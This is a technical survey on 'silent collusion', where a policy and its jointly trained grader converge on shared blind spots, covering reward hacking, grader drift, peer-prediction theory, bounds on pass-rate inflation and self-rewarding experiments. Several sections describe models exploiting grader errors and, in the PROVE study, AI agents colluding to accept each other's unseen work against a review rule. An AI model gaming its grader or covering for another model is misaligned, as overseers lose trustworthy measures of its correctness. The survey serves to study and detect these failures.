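# Detecting silent collusion between jointly trained policies and graders

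## How a model and its grader come to share blind spots

Silent collusion is a training failure in which an AI model and the program that scores it come to share the same mistakes, without any intent being required. The model produces wrong or unsafe answers, the scoring program accepts them, and the training score holds or climbs while the answers get no better. This can happen in reinforcement learning, where a model learns by trial and error against a score, when the scoring program is also learning during the same training.

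The model being trained, called the *policy*, produces a batch of answers to a prompt. The *grader* gives each answer a score, the *reward*, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) so that answers scoring above the batch average become more likely. The grader may be a verifier, which compares a final answer with a key or runs code against tests, or a reward model, a neural network that has learned from human comparisons which answers people prefer. It may also be a language model prompted to act as judge, or a discriminator, a network trained to tell the policy's outputs from reference outputs. The grader stands in for a check that would cost too much to run on every answer, such as having a mathematician read each proof. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, Gupta and Joshi (2026) point out that the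 algorithm behind most open reasoning models amplifies whatever the grader accepts, including answers it accepts by mistake.

### Why developers update the grader

A fixed grader becomes easier to exploit as training goes on, partly because training pushes the policy towards any output that scores highly, including outputs the grader scores wrongly. Gao, Schulman and Hilton studied this in 2023 with a set-up that *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) describes. A large "gold" reward model stood in for the human judges, a smaller reward model learned from its preferences, and the policy trained against the smaller one. Past a certain point, the smaller model's score kept rising while real quality fell. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) notes that this decline does not show up in the two curves developers usually watch, the reward and the policy's distance from its starting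 point.

The wrong answers also change. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, had 15 language models solve problems with known answers and then judge the solutions. Errors by strong models were harder to catch than errors by weak ones. One verifier rejected 68% of the wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% of those from a strong one. The study compared different models rather than stages of one training run, so it is only indirect evidence about training. Gupta and Joshi still treat the effect as a hypothesis for graders that have an answer key.

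Hong, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Cooper*, found evidence for updating the reward model during training. They first trained a small language model on mathematics against a reward model with fixed weights. Around step 120, the training reward jumped to nearly 1.0, the maximum, and accuracy on a standard test set fell from 58% to below 52%. In a second run, they updated the reward model at every step, and the reward stayed near 0.5 while accuracy kept improving. But in that run an independent, rule-based checker picked out correct answers for the reward model to learn from, so the result does not show that updating works without such a checker.

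### Four arrangements

In the simplest arrangement, the grader stays fixed. Training rewards the policy for getting the grader's approval, deserved or not, but does not move the grader towards the policy.

Developers can instead retrain the grader on the policy's new outputs. Whether this rewards agreement depends on where the labels for those outputs come from. Labels from people or a reliable rule penalise the grader for approving a bad answer, but labels derived from the grader's own verdicts may not. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) examines retraining with fresh preference feedback in every round, and finds that exploitation tends to shrink from round to round, though so do the gains.

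*DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes a mathematics system whose verifier was trained first on proofs scored by human experts and, in the last two rounds, on proofs labelled automatically. In the automatic procedure, the verifier examined each new proof many times, and a further check tested whether the flaws it reported were real. A proof received full marks if no attempt found a genuine flaw. If every attempt misses a flaw, the flawed proof therefore enters the verifier's next training set labelled as correct, and to that extent the procedure rewards agreement. There is no sign that this did serious harm here. Shao and colleagues report that the automatic labels matched expert judgement well, and human experts gave the finished system 118 of 120 points on a well-known university competition.

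In a third arrangement, the policy and grader share one set of weights. Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026) explain in *Soft-SVeRL* that with a separate fixed grader, the policy can raise its reward only by producing answers that the grader already scores highly, whereas with shared weights, an update can also raise the reward by making the grader more permissive. The ordinary training objective does not favour producing such answers over loosening the grader, so this arrangement rewards agreement unless developers add something to prevent it. Dash and colleagues call the end state "always-yes collapse". Some designs also reward consistency directly. In *Self-Evolving Deep Research via Joint Generation and Evaluation* (2026), one model both writes research reports and selects the criteria for scoring them. As evaluator, it earns an extra reward for criteria that make the report-writing more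 stable and reproducible, but a stable error could earn that reward too. The line between retraining and sharing weights is blurred in practice. Shao and colleagues, for example, started each round's proof writer from the verifier's weights.

The remaining option is to train the grader to oppose the policy. Such a grader is called a discriminator, and the method comes from image generation. The discriminator learns to distinguish the policy's outputs from reference examples, while the policy is rewarded for outputs that pass as references. *Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction* (2025) uses this method to stop a music model from exploiting its other rewards, but the discriminator's changing reward destabilised training. The method discourages collusion because the discriminator is penalised for accepting the policy's outputs as references,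 but it does not train the discriminator to judge correctness. According to *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026), the ideal discriminator's score for an answer is, up to a constant for each prompt, the logarithm of the answer's probability under the reference source divided by its probability under the policy. A mistake that both make equally often therefore gets no extra penalty for being wrong. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) addresses this by counting the discriminator's score only for answers that have already passed a separate verifier.

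### Collusion without intent

A *shared blind spot* is a kind of bad output that the policy produces and the grader accepts. *Joint training* is any training that updates both the policy and the grader, in turn or at the same time, with separate or shared weights. *Silent collusion* occurs when the two converge on shared blind spots during joint training, with no visible drop in the reward.

Ordinary exploitation of a fixed grader looks similar on a chart, but in the first run by Hong and colleagues, only the policy changed. It found weak points that the reward model had from the start. This difference matters in practice because developers can search a fixed grader for weak points before training begins, but that search cannot find a blind spot that forms later, during joint training. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) searches by fuzzing, which means feeding a verifier large numbers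 of altered answers to see which wrong ones it accepts.

Silent collusion can arise from two ordinary causes, the common origins of the model and grader and the way rewards are set up. Deliberate coordination, by contrast, would require models that exchange signals or reason about helping each other get a high score.

The best evidence that common origins lead to shared blind spots comes from a study that involved no training, so joint training could not have produced the overlap. In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked six models that answer questions about images to judge their own answers on five sets of medical questions. On average the models accepted 71.0% of their wrong answers, though medical images are a hard case and false acceptance was 22 to 34 percentage points lower on general ones. Each model then judged wrong answers from all six, without knowing which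 model had produced them. After adjusting for lenient judges and for errors that are generally hard to spot, Jin and colleagues found that the odds of acceptance were 2.3 to 8.5 times higher when the judge had made the error itself. Hiding the first answer and asking the model to answer again did not help much, since 79% of the new answers repeated the old error or were compatible with it. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) calls this kind of overlap "generator-verifier blind-spot alignment" and warns that a verifier can be excellent at catching random errors but poor at catching those of its own generator.

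The second cause is that a grader can score well by accepting work without checking it, if most of that work is right. *PROVE* (2026) considers an agent that must accept or reject a piece of work and earns 10 points if its verdict is right. If the work is right with probability *p*, accepting it unseen earns 10*p* points on average and rejecting it earns 10(1 − *p*), so accepting earns more whenever *p* is above one half. The model in that study solved 86–87% of its tasks, so blind acceptance would earn about 8.6 points and blind rejection about 1.4. A grader that learns from the outputs of a competent policy is in much the same position, unless it can tell whether a particular output is right.

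Only some grader errors become a problem. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) separates random errors, which a policy cannot learn to provoke, from systematic ones, which are tied to some feature of the answer. In arithmetic experiments by Egashira and colleagues, which Gupta and Joshi review, a policy trained with a grader that wrongly rewarded answers containing the word "python" got 0.6% of its answers right, compared with 85.6% under clean grading. When the same kind of fault occurred only half the time, the policy did not exploit it.

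### What the pass rate hides

The share of answers that a grader accepts, the pass rate, depends on three quantities. Accuracy is the share of answers that are in fact right. The true-positive rate is the share of right answers that the grader accepts, and the false-positive rate is the share of wrong answers that it accepts. Together they give:

pass rate = accuracy × true-positive rate + (1 − accuracy) × false-positive rate

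Suppose a policy produces 1,000 answers, of which 600 are right, and the grader accepts 95% of the right ones and 20% of the wrong ones. It passes 570 + 80 = 650 answers, or 65%. Later in training, the grader accepts 70% of the wrong answers, with everything else unchanged, so it passes 570 + 280 = 850, or 85%. The reward has risen by 20 points, although the policy is no more accurate. The *judge–truth gap*, which is the pass rate minus the accuracy, has grown from 5 points to 25. The last column of the table below gives rounded figures for a policy that reached the same pass rate by answering more questions correctly.

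| | Start | Grader accepts more wrong answers | Policy improves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 600 | 600 | 867 |
| Right answers accepted | 570 | 570 | 823 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 80 | 280 | 27 |
| Pass rate | 65% | 85% | 85% |
| Accuracy | 60% | 60% | 87% |
| Judge–truth gap | 5 points | 25 points | −2 points |

On a plot of the training reward the second and third columns are the same point.

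The gap is the number of wrongly accepted answers minus the number of wrongly rejected ones, as a share of all answers. At the start it is 80 − 30 = 50 in 1,000. A grader that makes many errors of both kinds can still have a gap of zero, because the errors cancel out. The share of accepted answers that are wrong is therefore also useful. It was about one in eight at the start and one in three after the grader loosened.

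A looser grader also weakens the learning signal. Gupta and Joshi show that the signal's strength scales with the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate. In the example, that difference falls from 0.75 to 0.25, so a real one-point gain in accuracy now raises the pass rate by a quarter of a point instead of three quarters.

### Grader drift and answer drift

A grader's false-positive rate can climb from 20% to 70% in two ways. In *grader drift*, the grader starts giving a different score to the same output. In *answer drift*, the policy's outputs move towards ones that an unchanged grader misjudges. Zhou and colleagues' result is purely answer drift, because the source of the answers changed while the verifier stayed the same.

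Grader drift and answer drift need different tests. To look for grader drift, developers can keep an *anchor set*, a fixed collection of outputs with trusted labels that the grader re-scores at every checkpoint. In the example, the anchor set is the 400 wrong answers from the start of training, and the drifted grader passes 280 of them, up from 80. This test does not detect pure answer drift. The grader still passes 80 of the old wrong answers, because the new errors are in answers that the anchor set does not contain. Comparing the grader with a saved copy of the original does not help either, since both accept the new errors. Only fresh labels on the policy's current outputs will reveal them. Dash and colleagues make a related point about shared weights: good calibration (agreement between a grader's confidence and how often it is right) on a held-out set does not establish how the grader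 performs on the policy's current outputs. Both drifts can occur together in joint training, so a negative result on one test is no evidence about the other drift.

Both tests rely on labels from outside the training loop, and extra logging cannot replace them. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) proves, for the simpler case of a fixed verifier, that the complete record of prompts, answers, verdicts and gradients looks statistically the same whether every accepted answer is right or some are wrong. A method for detecting silent collusion therefore needs information that did not pass through the loop. The paper gets this information from audits, which reveal whether each answer in a sample of accepted answers is correct.

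## Theory: why the training reward cannot reveal the problem

Suppose a developer asks two reviewers whether an output is safe and gives each of them a point when their reports match. Half of the outputs are safe, each reviewer is right 90% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. Honest reports match when both reviewers are right or both are wrong, so they match in 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of cases. If both reviewers always answer "safe", their reports match in 100% of cases, and neither has to look at the output. They then receive the maximum reward, which carries no information about whether the outputs are safe.

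### Paying for agreement

This is a known difficulty in *peer prediction*, a family of schemes that pay people for reports nobody can check, based on how each person's report compares with other people's. *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (Kong, Schoenebeck and Ligett, 2016) describes it in terms of equilibria, patterns of behaviour from which no participant gains by departing alone. Honest reporting is one equilibrium, but it typically does not pay best, and there are also uninformative equilibria in which everyone gives the same fixed report. The paper also describes an experiment in which online workers reported truthfully more often for a flat fee than under peer-prediction payments, although nobody had told them that honesty was an equilibrium.

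Reviewers can reach blind agreement without planning it. *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports* (Frongillo, Kash and Monroe, 2025) models reviewers who form a graded impression of quality and report "high" when it exceeds a threshold. In one example, each impression is a shared component plus private noise, both following a standard bell curve, and the threshold starts at 0.1, just above the average. By that rule, a reviewer with an impression of 0.11 should report "high". But the chance that the other reviewer's impression also exceeds 0.1 is only about 0.48, so "low" is more likely to match. Reviewers near the threshold switch to "low", which raises the effective threshold to perhaps 0.13, where the same reasoning applies. Eventually everyone reports "low" about everything. A threshold that starts below the average falls until everyone reports "high", and only a threshold of exactly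 zero does not move. The model is an analogy for grader training, because these reviewers choose their best response and a neural network in training does not, but it shows that small adjustments are enough to produce blind agreement.

*Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency* (Dasgupta and Ghosh, 2013) proposed a standard correction that subtracts the agreement expected by chance. It estimates chance agreement by comparing one reviewer's report with the other's report on an unrelated item. In the opening game, honest reviewers now earn 0.82 − 0.50 = 0.32 points on average, and reviewers who always answer "safe" earn 1 − 1 = 0. Frongillo and colleagues find that this rule makes blind agreement unstable in their bell-curve model.

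The correction is weaker when most outputs are good. If 90% of outputs are safe, honest reviewers would match on unrelated items about 70% of the time, which leaves them only 0.12 points. The correction also penalises only constant reports. Suppose both reviewers answer "safe" whenever an answer has a confident opening, and half of all answers do, regardless of safety. Their reports match every time on the same item and half the time on unrelated ones, so they earn 0.5 points, more than honest reviewers. Frongillo and colleagues mention this problem, with the first word of an essay as their example, and set it aside. A policy and grader with a shared blind spot likewise both respond to a feature unrelated to correctness.

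*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) uses peer prediction to evaluate and train language models. It proves theorems for the case where one participant deceives and the others stay honest, and leaves collusion among participants as an open problem. *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2016) studies a simpler scheme that sometimes compares a report with a trusted evaluation and otherwise gives an unconditional reward. This scheme gave stronger incentives than a large set of peer-prediction schemes and needed less access to ground truth. For a developer with few trusted labels, this result favours checking the grader directly over refining a reward for agreement.

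The agreement game applies to graders that learn from agreement, whether with the policy or with other graders. *Sci-CoE* (He, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which one model writes both solutions to science problems and strategies for checking them, and a fixed outside model applies the strategies. If strategies earned reward just for passing solutions, a trivial one such as a formatting check would do as well as any, so the system also rewards strategies for being varied and on topic. The paper also notes that once every strategy accepts every solution, all solutions earn the same reward and the solver has nothing to learn from. A complete collapse therefore shows in the training log as a maximum reward with no spread between answers, but a blind spot for one kind of error does not produce this pattern, because the grader still rejects other errors.

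### When accurate feedback rewards blind acceptance

Graders can have a reason to accept work they haven't seen even when they aren't rewarded for agreeing. In the game that *PROVE* studies, two AI agents each complete a task and then review the other's work, over ten episodes. Accurate feedback shows each agent whether its verdict matched the true quality of the work. The rules allow an agent to accept only after receiving the other's complete work log. In the main version of the game, the log runs to thousands of characters and the agents can exchange only about a thousand, so every acceptance breaks the rule. But as the previous section showed, accepting unseen work earns more than rejecting it whenever the probability *p* that the work is right exceeds one half. Since *p* is about 0.87, an agent that obeys the rule and rejects is marked wrong in most episodes.

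An obvious remedy is to penalise the acceptance of bad work. Suppose a right verdict earns 1 point, a wrong rejection costs 1, and a wrong acceptance costs 1 + λ, where λ is the extra penalty. Accepting unseen work then earns *p* − (1 − *p*)(1 + λ) on average, and rejecting it earns (1 − *p*) − *p*. Accepting still pays more when

*p* > (2 + λ) / (4 + λ)

At *p* = 0.87, the penalty must exceed about 11 to change which choice is better, and at *p* = 0.95 it must exceed 36. A penalty that works early in training can therefore stop working as the policy improves.

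*PROVE* bases the reward on evidence instead. Without the log, rejecting earns 0 and accepting earns −1, so rejecting is better at every value of *p*. With the log, a right verdict earns 1 and a wrong one earns −1. After 192 training interactions, the share of episodes in which both agents accepted without the log fell from 65.0% to 1.0%, while success on the agents' own tasks hardly changed (87.0% before, 86.5% after). When paired with an untrained partner, the trained agent accepted without the log in 8.5% of its verdicts, compared with 72.5% when both agents were untrained.

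In this study, "collusion" means that both agents broke the reviewing rule. Most of the work they accepted was right, and acceptances of defective work fell from 9.8% to 4.0% of all verdicts. The original drift occurred through notes the agents wrote to themselves in memory, while their weights stayed the same. The remedy depends on outside information, because the environment checks whether the log arrived and has ground truth on whether the work was right.

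### Two ways to raise the same reward

When policy and grader share weights, there is a more direct route to a looser grader. Let θ stand for the weights, π_θ(*y* | *x*) for the probability that the model gives answer *y* to prompt *x*, and r_θ(*x*, *y*) for the probability that the same model, acting as grader, accepts that answer. Training tries to raise the expected reward

J(θ) = E[ r_θ(*x*, *y*) ], with *y* sampled from π_θ

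The weights appear here twice, in the sampling of answers and in the grading, so the gradient (the direction in which a small change to the weights raises J fastest) has two terms:

∇J = E[ r_θ(*x*, *y*) ∇log π_θ(*y* | *x*) ] + E[ ∇r_θ(*x*, *y*) ]

The first term makes the policy more likely to produce answers the grader accepts. The second makes the grader more likely to accept the same answers. Dash and colleagues call this "gradient coupling". Both terms raise the reward J, so a developer who watches only J cannot tell their effects apart.

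Standard policy-gradient training, however, does not compute the second term. It treats each answer's reward as a plain number and adjusts only the probability of the answer's text. The pressure must reach the grader some other way, and there are at least three possibilities.

One is a side effect of the first term. Call the two terms g₁ and g₂, and suppose training takes a small step of size η along g₁ alone. The expected reward then changes by approximately

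η (g₁·g₁ + g₁·g₂)

The product g₁·g₁ comes from the change in the answers and is never negative. The product g₁·g₂ is the side effect on the grader, and it is positive if the weight changes that make accepted answers more likely also make the model more approving. Its sign cannot be determined by algebra alone, but Dash and colleagues give a reason to expect it to be positive. The generator and verifier start with the same biases, so the answers the model produces most readily may be the ones it is most overconfident about. Instruction-following got worse in their run without safeguards, but the run did not isolate this side effect from other causes.

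The pressure can also come from the way the training code assigns credit. A language model's verdict is sampled text, like its answer. Let *z* be the verdict, ρ_θ(*z* | *x*, *y*) its probability, and d(*z*) equal to 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". Then

E[ ∇r_θ(*x*, *y*) ] = E[ d(*z*) ∇log ρ_θ(*z* | *x*, *y*) ]

The right-hand side has the same form as the first term of ∇J, so code that assigns credit to the whole transcript, including both answer and verdict, computes both terms whether or not the developer intended it. Leaving the verdict text out of the update removes the second term.

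Dash and colleagues use this expression with a minus sign as a safeguard. Their grader checks each response against a checklist and votes several times on each item. A penalty lowers the probability of "yes" on items that received at least one "yes" vote, but only in responses that failed the checklist as a whole. A complete blind spot produces bad responses that pass every item, and these escape the penalty.

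The last possibility is the grader's training labels, which Shao and colleagues assign automatically. In Dash and colleagues' system, an item that gets "yes" in at least 75% of votes can enter the grader's training data as a correct example, although examples with known labels counteract this. When the policy and grader have separate weights, the policy's reward has no gradient path to the grader, so the main places to look are the labels and any reward for agreement.

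### Limits on the judge–truth gap

None of this says how large the damage can become. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, derives limits for judges that have no reference answer. Let A be the policy's accuracy, FPR the grader's false-positive rate and FNR the share of right answers that it rejects. The formula for the pass rate in the previous section gives

judge–truth gap = (1 − A) × FPR − A × FNR

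The false-positive rate is at most 1 and the subtracted term is never negative, so the gap is at most 1 − A. That is at most 80 points for a policy that is right 20% of the time and 5 points for one that is right 95% of the time. In Zhou's experiments, low-accuracy policies came close to this limit.

The bound follows from arithmetic and assumes nothing about the models, but A must be the current accuracy, because the bound rises if training makes the policy less accurate. Zhou also uses the accuracy at the start of training, because accuracy hardly changed in those experiments. The bound counts all errors equally, so at 99% accuracy the gap cannot exceed one percentage point, even if the remaining errors are the dangerous ones. Computing the bound also requires a measurement of accuracy, which the reward does not provide.

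#### A judge that answers first

Zhou's second bound applies to a judge that writes down its own answer before using the policy's answer, and accepts only if the two match exactly. If this judge accepts a wrong answer, it must have written the same wrong answer itself. The false-positive rate therefore cannot exceed the judge's error rate *on the problems that the policy got wrong*.

The argument so far does not require the judge to be independent of the policy. Independence matters when a developer estimates the judge's error rate from problems it solved without seeing the policy's answer. If seeing that answer influences what the judge writes down, the estimate is too low. Zhou tests for this influence using a judge that was told to solve the problem itself but not made to commit to an answer first. It accepted 71.9% of wrong answers, although its own error rate implied at most 7%. If it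 was comparing answers as instructed, the candidate answer must have influenced its solution. From the excess of 0.649, Zhou calculates that at least 2 × 0.649² = 0.84 nats, or about 1.2 bits, of information passed from the candidate answer into the judge's answer.

The bound gives much less protection when the judge and policy make the same mistakes. Suppose the policy gets 20 problems in 100 wrong and the judge gets 10 wrong. If their errors are independent, the judge gets about 2 of the policy's 20 wrong, and the ceiling on the false-positive rate is 10%. If all 10 of the judge's errors are among those 20, the ceiling is 50%. If the judge instead gets all 20 wrong, the ceiling is 100% and the bound guarantees nothing. A developer is most likely to have the judge's error rate over all 100 problems, which does not distinguish the first two cases because it is 10% in both.

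A false acceptance requires the policy and grader to give the same wrong answer, not just to fail on the same problem. In medical-image tests by Jin and colleagues, most second attempts repeated the earlier error or were compatible with it, which suggests that shared wrong answers can be common.

Zhou's own experiment was favourable in this respect because an answer format that suppressed reasoning held the policy to about 20% accuracy, while the same model solved 93% of the problems when it worked as judge. In ordinary joint training, no such handicap separates the policy from the grader. Zhou acknowledges that strongly correlated errors would loosen the guarantee, and that the method needs a judge that can solve the task and answers that can be matched exactly. For a small judge that could not solve the programming problems, committing to an answer first widened the gap.

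#### A panel of judges

Adding judges with the same weakness helps less than it seems. Zhou's third result assumes that all the judges respond to a single shared signal, how plausible an answer looks, and that no judge becomes less likely to accept a wrong answer as it looks more plausible. The panel may combine its verdicts by any *monotone* rule, meaning that changing a vote from "reject" to "accept" never changes the outcome from "accept" to "reject". Majority voting and unanimity are both monotone.

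In the proof, each judge gets a random number between 0 and 1 and accepts if that number is no greater than its acceptance probability. If the wrong answer becomes more plausible while the random numbers stay fixed, acceptance probabilities can only rise, so no judge switches from "accept" to "reject", and under a monotone rule neither does the panel. Training that makes wrong answers more plausible therefore cannot lower the panel's false-positive rate and will usually raise it. If every judge is almost certain to accept a wrong answer, the panel is almost certain to accept it too.

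For example, suppose half of the wrong answers are clumsy and half are plausible, and each of three judges accepts 10% of the clumsy ones and 90% of the plausible ones. Each judge then has a false-positive rate of 50%. If their errors were independent, all three would accept a wrong answer 12.5% of the time. The actual figure is the average of 0.1³ and 0.9³, or 36.5%. If training then turns every wrong answer into a plausible one, the figure rises to 0.9³, or 72.9%.

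Even at that point, requiring unanimity does better than using a single judge, which would accept 90% of wrong answers. Under this result, a panel can still reduce false acceptances, and its rate is near 100% only where every judge's rate is near 100%. In Zhou's tests, a unanimous panel from three model families still accepted 55% of the wrong answers after training. The theorem's most important assumption is that the judges share one signal. It does not apply to a panel that includes a judge that runs the code or looks up the cited source, because such a judge can reject an answer however plausible it looks.

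### What correlated errors cost

Between full independence and a single shared signal there are degrees of overlap, and a standard formula shows how quickly the benefit of extra verifiers disappears. Suppose each of M verifiers is wrong with probability ε, and the errors of any two have correlation ρ, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. The variance of the sum of their errors is M × ε(1 − ε) from the individual verifiers plus M(M − 1) × ρε(1 − ε) from the pairs. Dividing by M² gives the variance of the average, which He and colleagues use to argue for varied checking strategies:

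variance = ε(1 − ε)/M × [1 + (M − 1)ρ]

With ε = 0.2 and M = 10, the variance is 0.016 if the verifiers are independent and 0.088 if ρ = 0.5, more than five times as large. A single verifier has a variance of 0.16, so the ten correlated verifiers reduce the variance less than two independent ones would. Adding more verifiers would hardly help, because the variance cannot fall below ρε(1 − ε), which is 0.08 here. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* cites a panel of nine judges from seven model families that provided about as much information as two independent votes, which would correspond to ρ of roughly 0.44 in this formula.

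The formula describes only how much the verifiers' verdicts vary. If every verifier always accepts a certain kind of bad answer, their verdicts on those answers have zero variance but are all wrong. Close agreement among verifiers is therefore weak evidence that they are right.

*Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* analyses verifiers in a chain, where an answer must pass every check. Each wrong answer has its own probability α of passing a check. The answers that survive the early checks are mostly those with a high α, so later checks face harder cases and remove fewer of them. Let p₀ be the share of answers that are right at the outset, and suppose for now that right answers always pass. After *k* checks, the share of surviving answers that are right is

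p₀ / (p₀ + (1 − p₀) × E[α^*k*])

If a fraction *b* of the wrong answers passes every time, E[α^*k*] cannot fall below *b*, and no number of checks can raise the share of right answers above p₀ / (p₀ + (1 − p₀)*b*). If half the answers are right initially and the blind spot covers 10% of the errors, the ceiling is 91%. If training moved the policy's errors into the blind spot until it covered half of them, with accuracy unchanged, the ceiling would fall to 67%.

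Correlation does damage even without a complete blind spot. In one worked example, each check passes 30% of wrong answers on average and the verdicts have a correlation of 0.3:

| Checks passed | Share right, if errors were independent | Share right, with correlated errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.9% | 76.9% |
| 2 | 91.7% | 86.7% |
| 5 | 99.8% | 95.3% |
| 10 | 99.9994% | 98.2% |

The two columns are identical after one check, so testing a single check does not reveal the error in the forecast. Extra checks can even lower the share of right answers among the survivors if the verifier also rejects some right answers. In a second example, this share peaks at 78.7% after five checks and falls to 62.3% after twenty, because the later checks remove right answers faster than they remove the hardest errors.

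These figures come from calculation and simulated data, and the model treats all the checks as interchangeable members of one family. The model is mainly useful in practice as a measurement procedure. A developer collects wrong answers from the policy and has the verifier judge each one repeatedly. With a large enough sample of answers, two verdicts per answer are enough to estimate the correlation. Estimating the ceiling takes far more verdicts per answer. In simulation, five were barely enough to distinguish a verifier that always accepts a tenth of the errors from one that accepts those same errors 97% of the time, but fifty were enough. Both estimates require knowing which of the policy's answers are wrong, so they need an answer key that comes from neither the policy nor the grader.

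## Self-grading models checked against a hidden answer key

Because school mathematics problems have known answers, researchers can let a model grade its own solutions during training while keeping the correct answers hidden from both policy and grader, for measurement only. With this *hidden answer key*, they can measure the accuracy and the false-positive rate on the policy's current outputs at any point in training. The best-known early experiments on self-rewarding training, in which a model learns from its own judgements, relied mostly on weaker measurements.

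### The first self-rewarding models

In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 2, Meta's 70-billion-parameter language model, to both answer prompts and grade its own answers. They first fine-tuned it on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 worked examples of grading. The model then wrote four answers to each new prompt and scored each answer three times on a five-point scale, and the average became the reward. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) then trained the model to favour the highest-scoring answer over the lowest-scoring one. The updated model repeated the process with new prompts.

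Yuan and colleagues claimed that the model improved in both roles, so that each round supplied better training data than the last. To measure the quality of its answers, they had GPT-4 compare them with GPT-4 Turbo's on 805 prompts. The model won 9.94% of these comparisons before the first self-rewarding round, 15.38% after it and 20.44% after the second. The researchers also compared answers to 50 prompts themselves, without knowing which model had written which, and their preferences also favored the later models.

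GPT-4 and the researchers both judged the answers by reading them. The average answer grew from 1,092 to 2,552 characters over the two rounds, which Yuan and colleagues note may have influenced the judgments. Over the same rounds, accuracy fell on four of the five benchmarks with answer keys in the main table, including a drop from 60.27% to 57.70% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They suggest that the training prompts had little to do with these tests, which is plausible. The decline is not evidence of a shared blind spot, but it does show that a win rate can double while correctness stays level or declines.

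*Self-Rewarding Language Models* tested its grader on human-written answers that people had ranked. The grader's agreement with the human ranking of a pair rose from 78.7% to 81.7% over training. The answers were fixed, so they were in effect an anchor set, and the rise is evidence against harmful grader drift. The test did not cover answers the model itself had learned to write, and the paper leaves open whether the method is prone to reward hacking, in which a model exploits a grader's errors.

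*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) added a third role, a meta-judge that compares two of the model's own judgements of the same answer, so that the model also trains as a judge. Four rounds of training raised an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model's length-adjusted win rate from 22.9% to 39.4%. The same loop without a meta-judge reached 35.5%. GPT-4 again decided the comparisons.

The paper also reports what looks like early grader drift. The meta-judge preferred the judgement that gave the higher score in 63% of cases in the first round and 98% in the second. The judge learned from these preferences, and its average score for answers by the untrained starting model rose from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of 5. A uniform rise does no direct harm under DPO, which uses only the order of the scores, but scores crowded near the maximum make good and bad answers harder to separate. Agreement with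 human rankings improved at first, but the improvement did not last. The last two rounds trained only the answer-writing role.

Later studies found that the loop's training signal tends to fade. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models*, ran the 2024 method for four rounds and had an outside model, GPT-4o-mini, score the pairs. The score gap between preferred and rejected answers shrank ninefold, which left DPO little to learn from. They restored the gap by drawing rejected answers from the starting model, which raised one model's win rate from 19.7% to 29.4%. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) notes that existing methods performed poorly in mathematics. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) offers theoretical guarantees for an iterative loop but defines the reward as the log-probability that the model assigns to its own answer, so a confident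 mistake can receive as high a reward as a confident correct answer. Tan, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop*, compared such rewards with true labels, mostly in training by majority vote, and found that they drifted towards favouring confident mistakes.

### When the answers change

Zhou's experiments, whose theory the previous section covered, used a hidden answer key. The main policy was Qwen3-4B, an open-weight model with four billion parameters, trained on GSM8K math problems. In each of two rounds, the model wrote four answers to each of 128 training problems, then judged them itself. As judge, it received the problem, the answer and a short justification, but no reference solution. It returned a score between 0 and 1, and answers scoring at least 0.5 were accepted. For each problem, an accepted answer and a rejected one formed a pair for direct preference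 optimization (DPO). The hidden key held the correct final answers to 1,319 separate test problems, and a program checked whether the model's answers matched them exactly. The key was never included in a prompt and did not affect the reward.

Training raised the judge's pass rate on the test problems from 72% to 94%, while accuracy stayed at about 20% across three runs. The gap between pass rate and accuracy grew from about 52 points to 74, close to the maximum of 80 possible at that accuracy. Model size made little difference on a smaller test set, where models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, each judging itself, ended with gaps of 53 to 64 points.

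Zhou also ran a control that rewarded exact matches with the correct answer. Comparing it with the main runs showed that the inflation came from the judge's verdicts rather than the training algorithm. But correct rewards did not make the model more capable either, so the flat accuracy in the main runs is not evidence that the judge limited the policy's learning. A more likely cause is the answer format, which did not allow step-by-step reasoning.

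The 72% and 94% come from a model that was judging its own answers while in training, so these figures alone cannot separate changes in the answers from changes in the grader. Other measurements in the study used judges that the training did not change. Zhou had Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-12B, which come from other developers, grade the test answers alongside a Qwen judge. After training, the strictest of the three accepted 57% of the wrong answers, and another accepted 92%, up from 76%. A larger, 14-billion-parameter Qwen judge accepted 77%. Even when all three families had to agree, 55% of the wrong answers passed in one run, and 65% on average over three runs.

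The panel's verdicts on individual problems suggest that training created much of this blind spot. After training, all three judges accepted the model's answer on 255 problems where they had not all accepted it before. On 117 of these, no judge had accepted the earlier answer. A judge with fixed weights cannot become more lenient, so the answers must have changed.

#### Runs with and without inflation

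In a second set of runs, Gemma-3-12B served as both policy and judge. Its pass rate rose by 16 to 21 points in three of the five runs, with accuracy unchanged, but did not rise in the other two. Zhou then had Qwen3-4B, which had played no part in this training, grade the answers from three of the runs. Qwen's false-positive rate rose from 35% to 62% and 64% on two inflated runs and ended at 31% on a run without inflation. Without the key, the increase in answers Qwen passed would have looked like independent confirmation that the Gemma model had improved.

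One sign of the inflation was visible without the answer key. In the inflated runs, the share of answers cut off at the length limit rose from 14% to between 40% and 44%, while the other two runs ended at 12% and 23%. Answers can also get longer for innocent reasons, so this is only a reason to look more closely.

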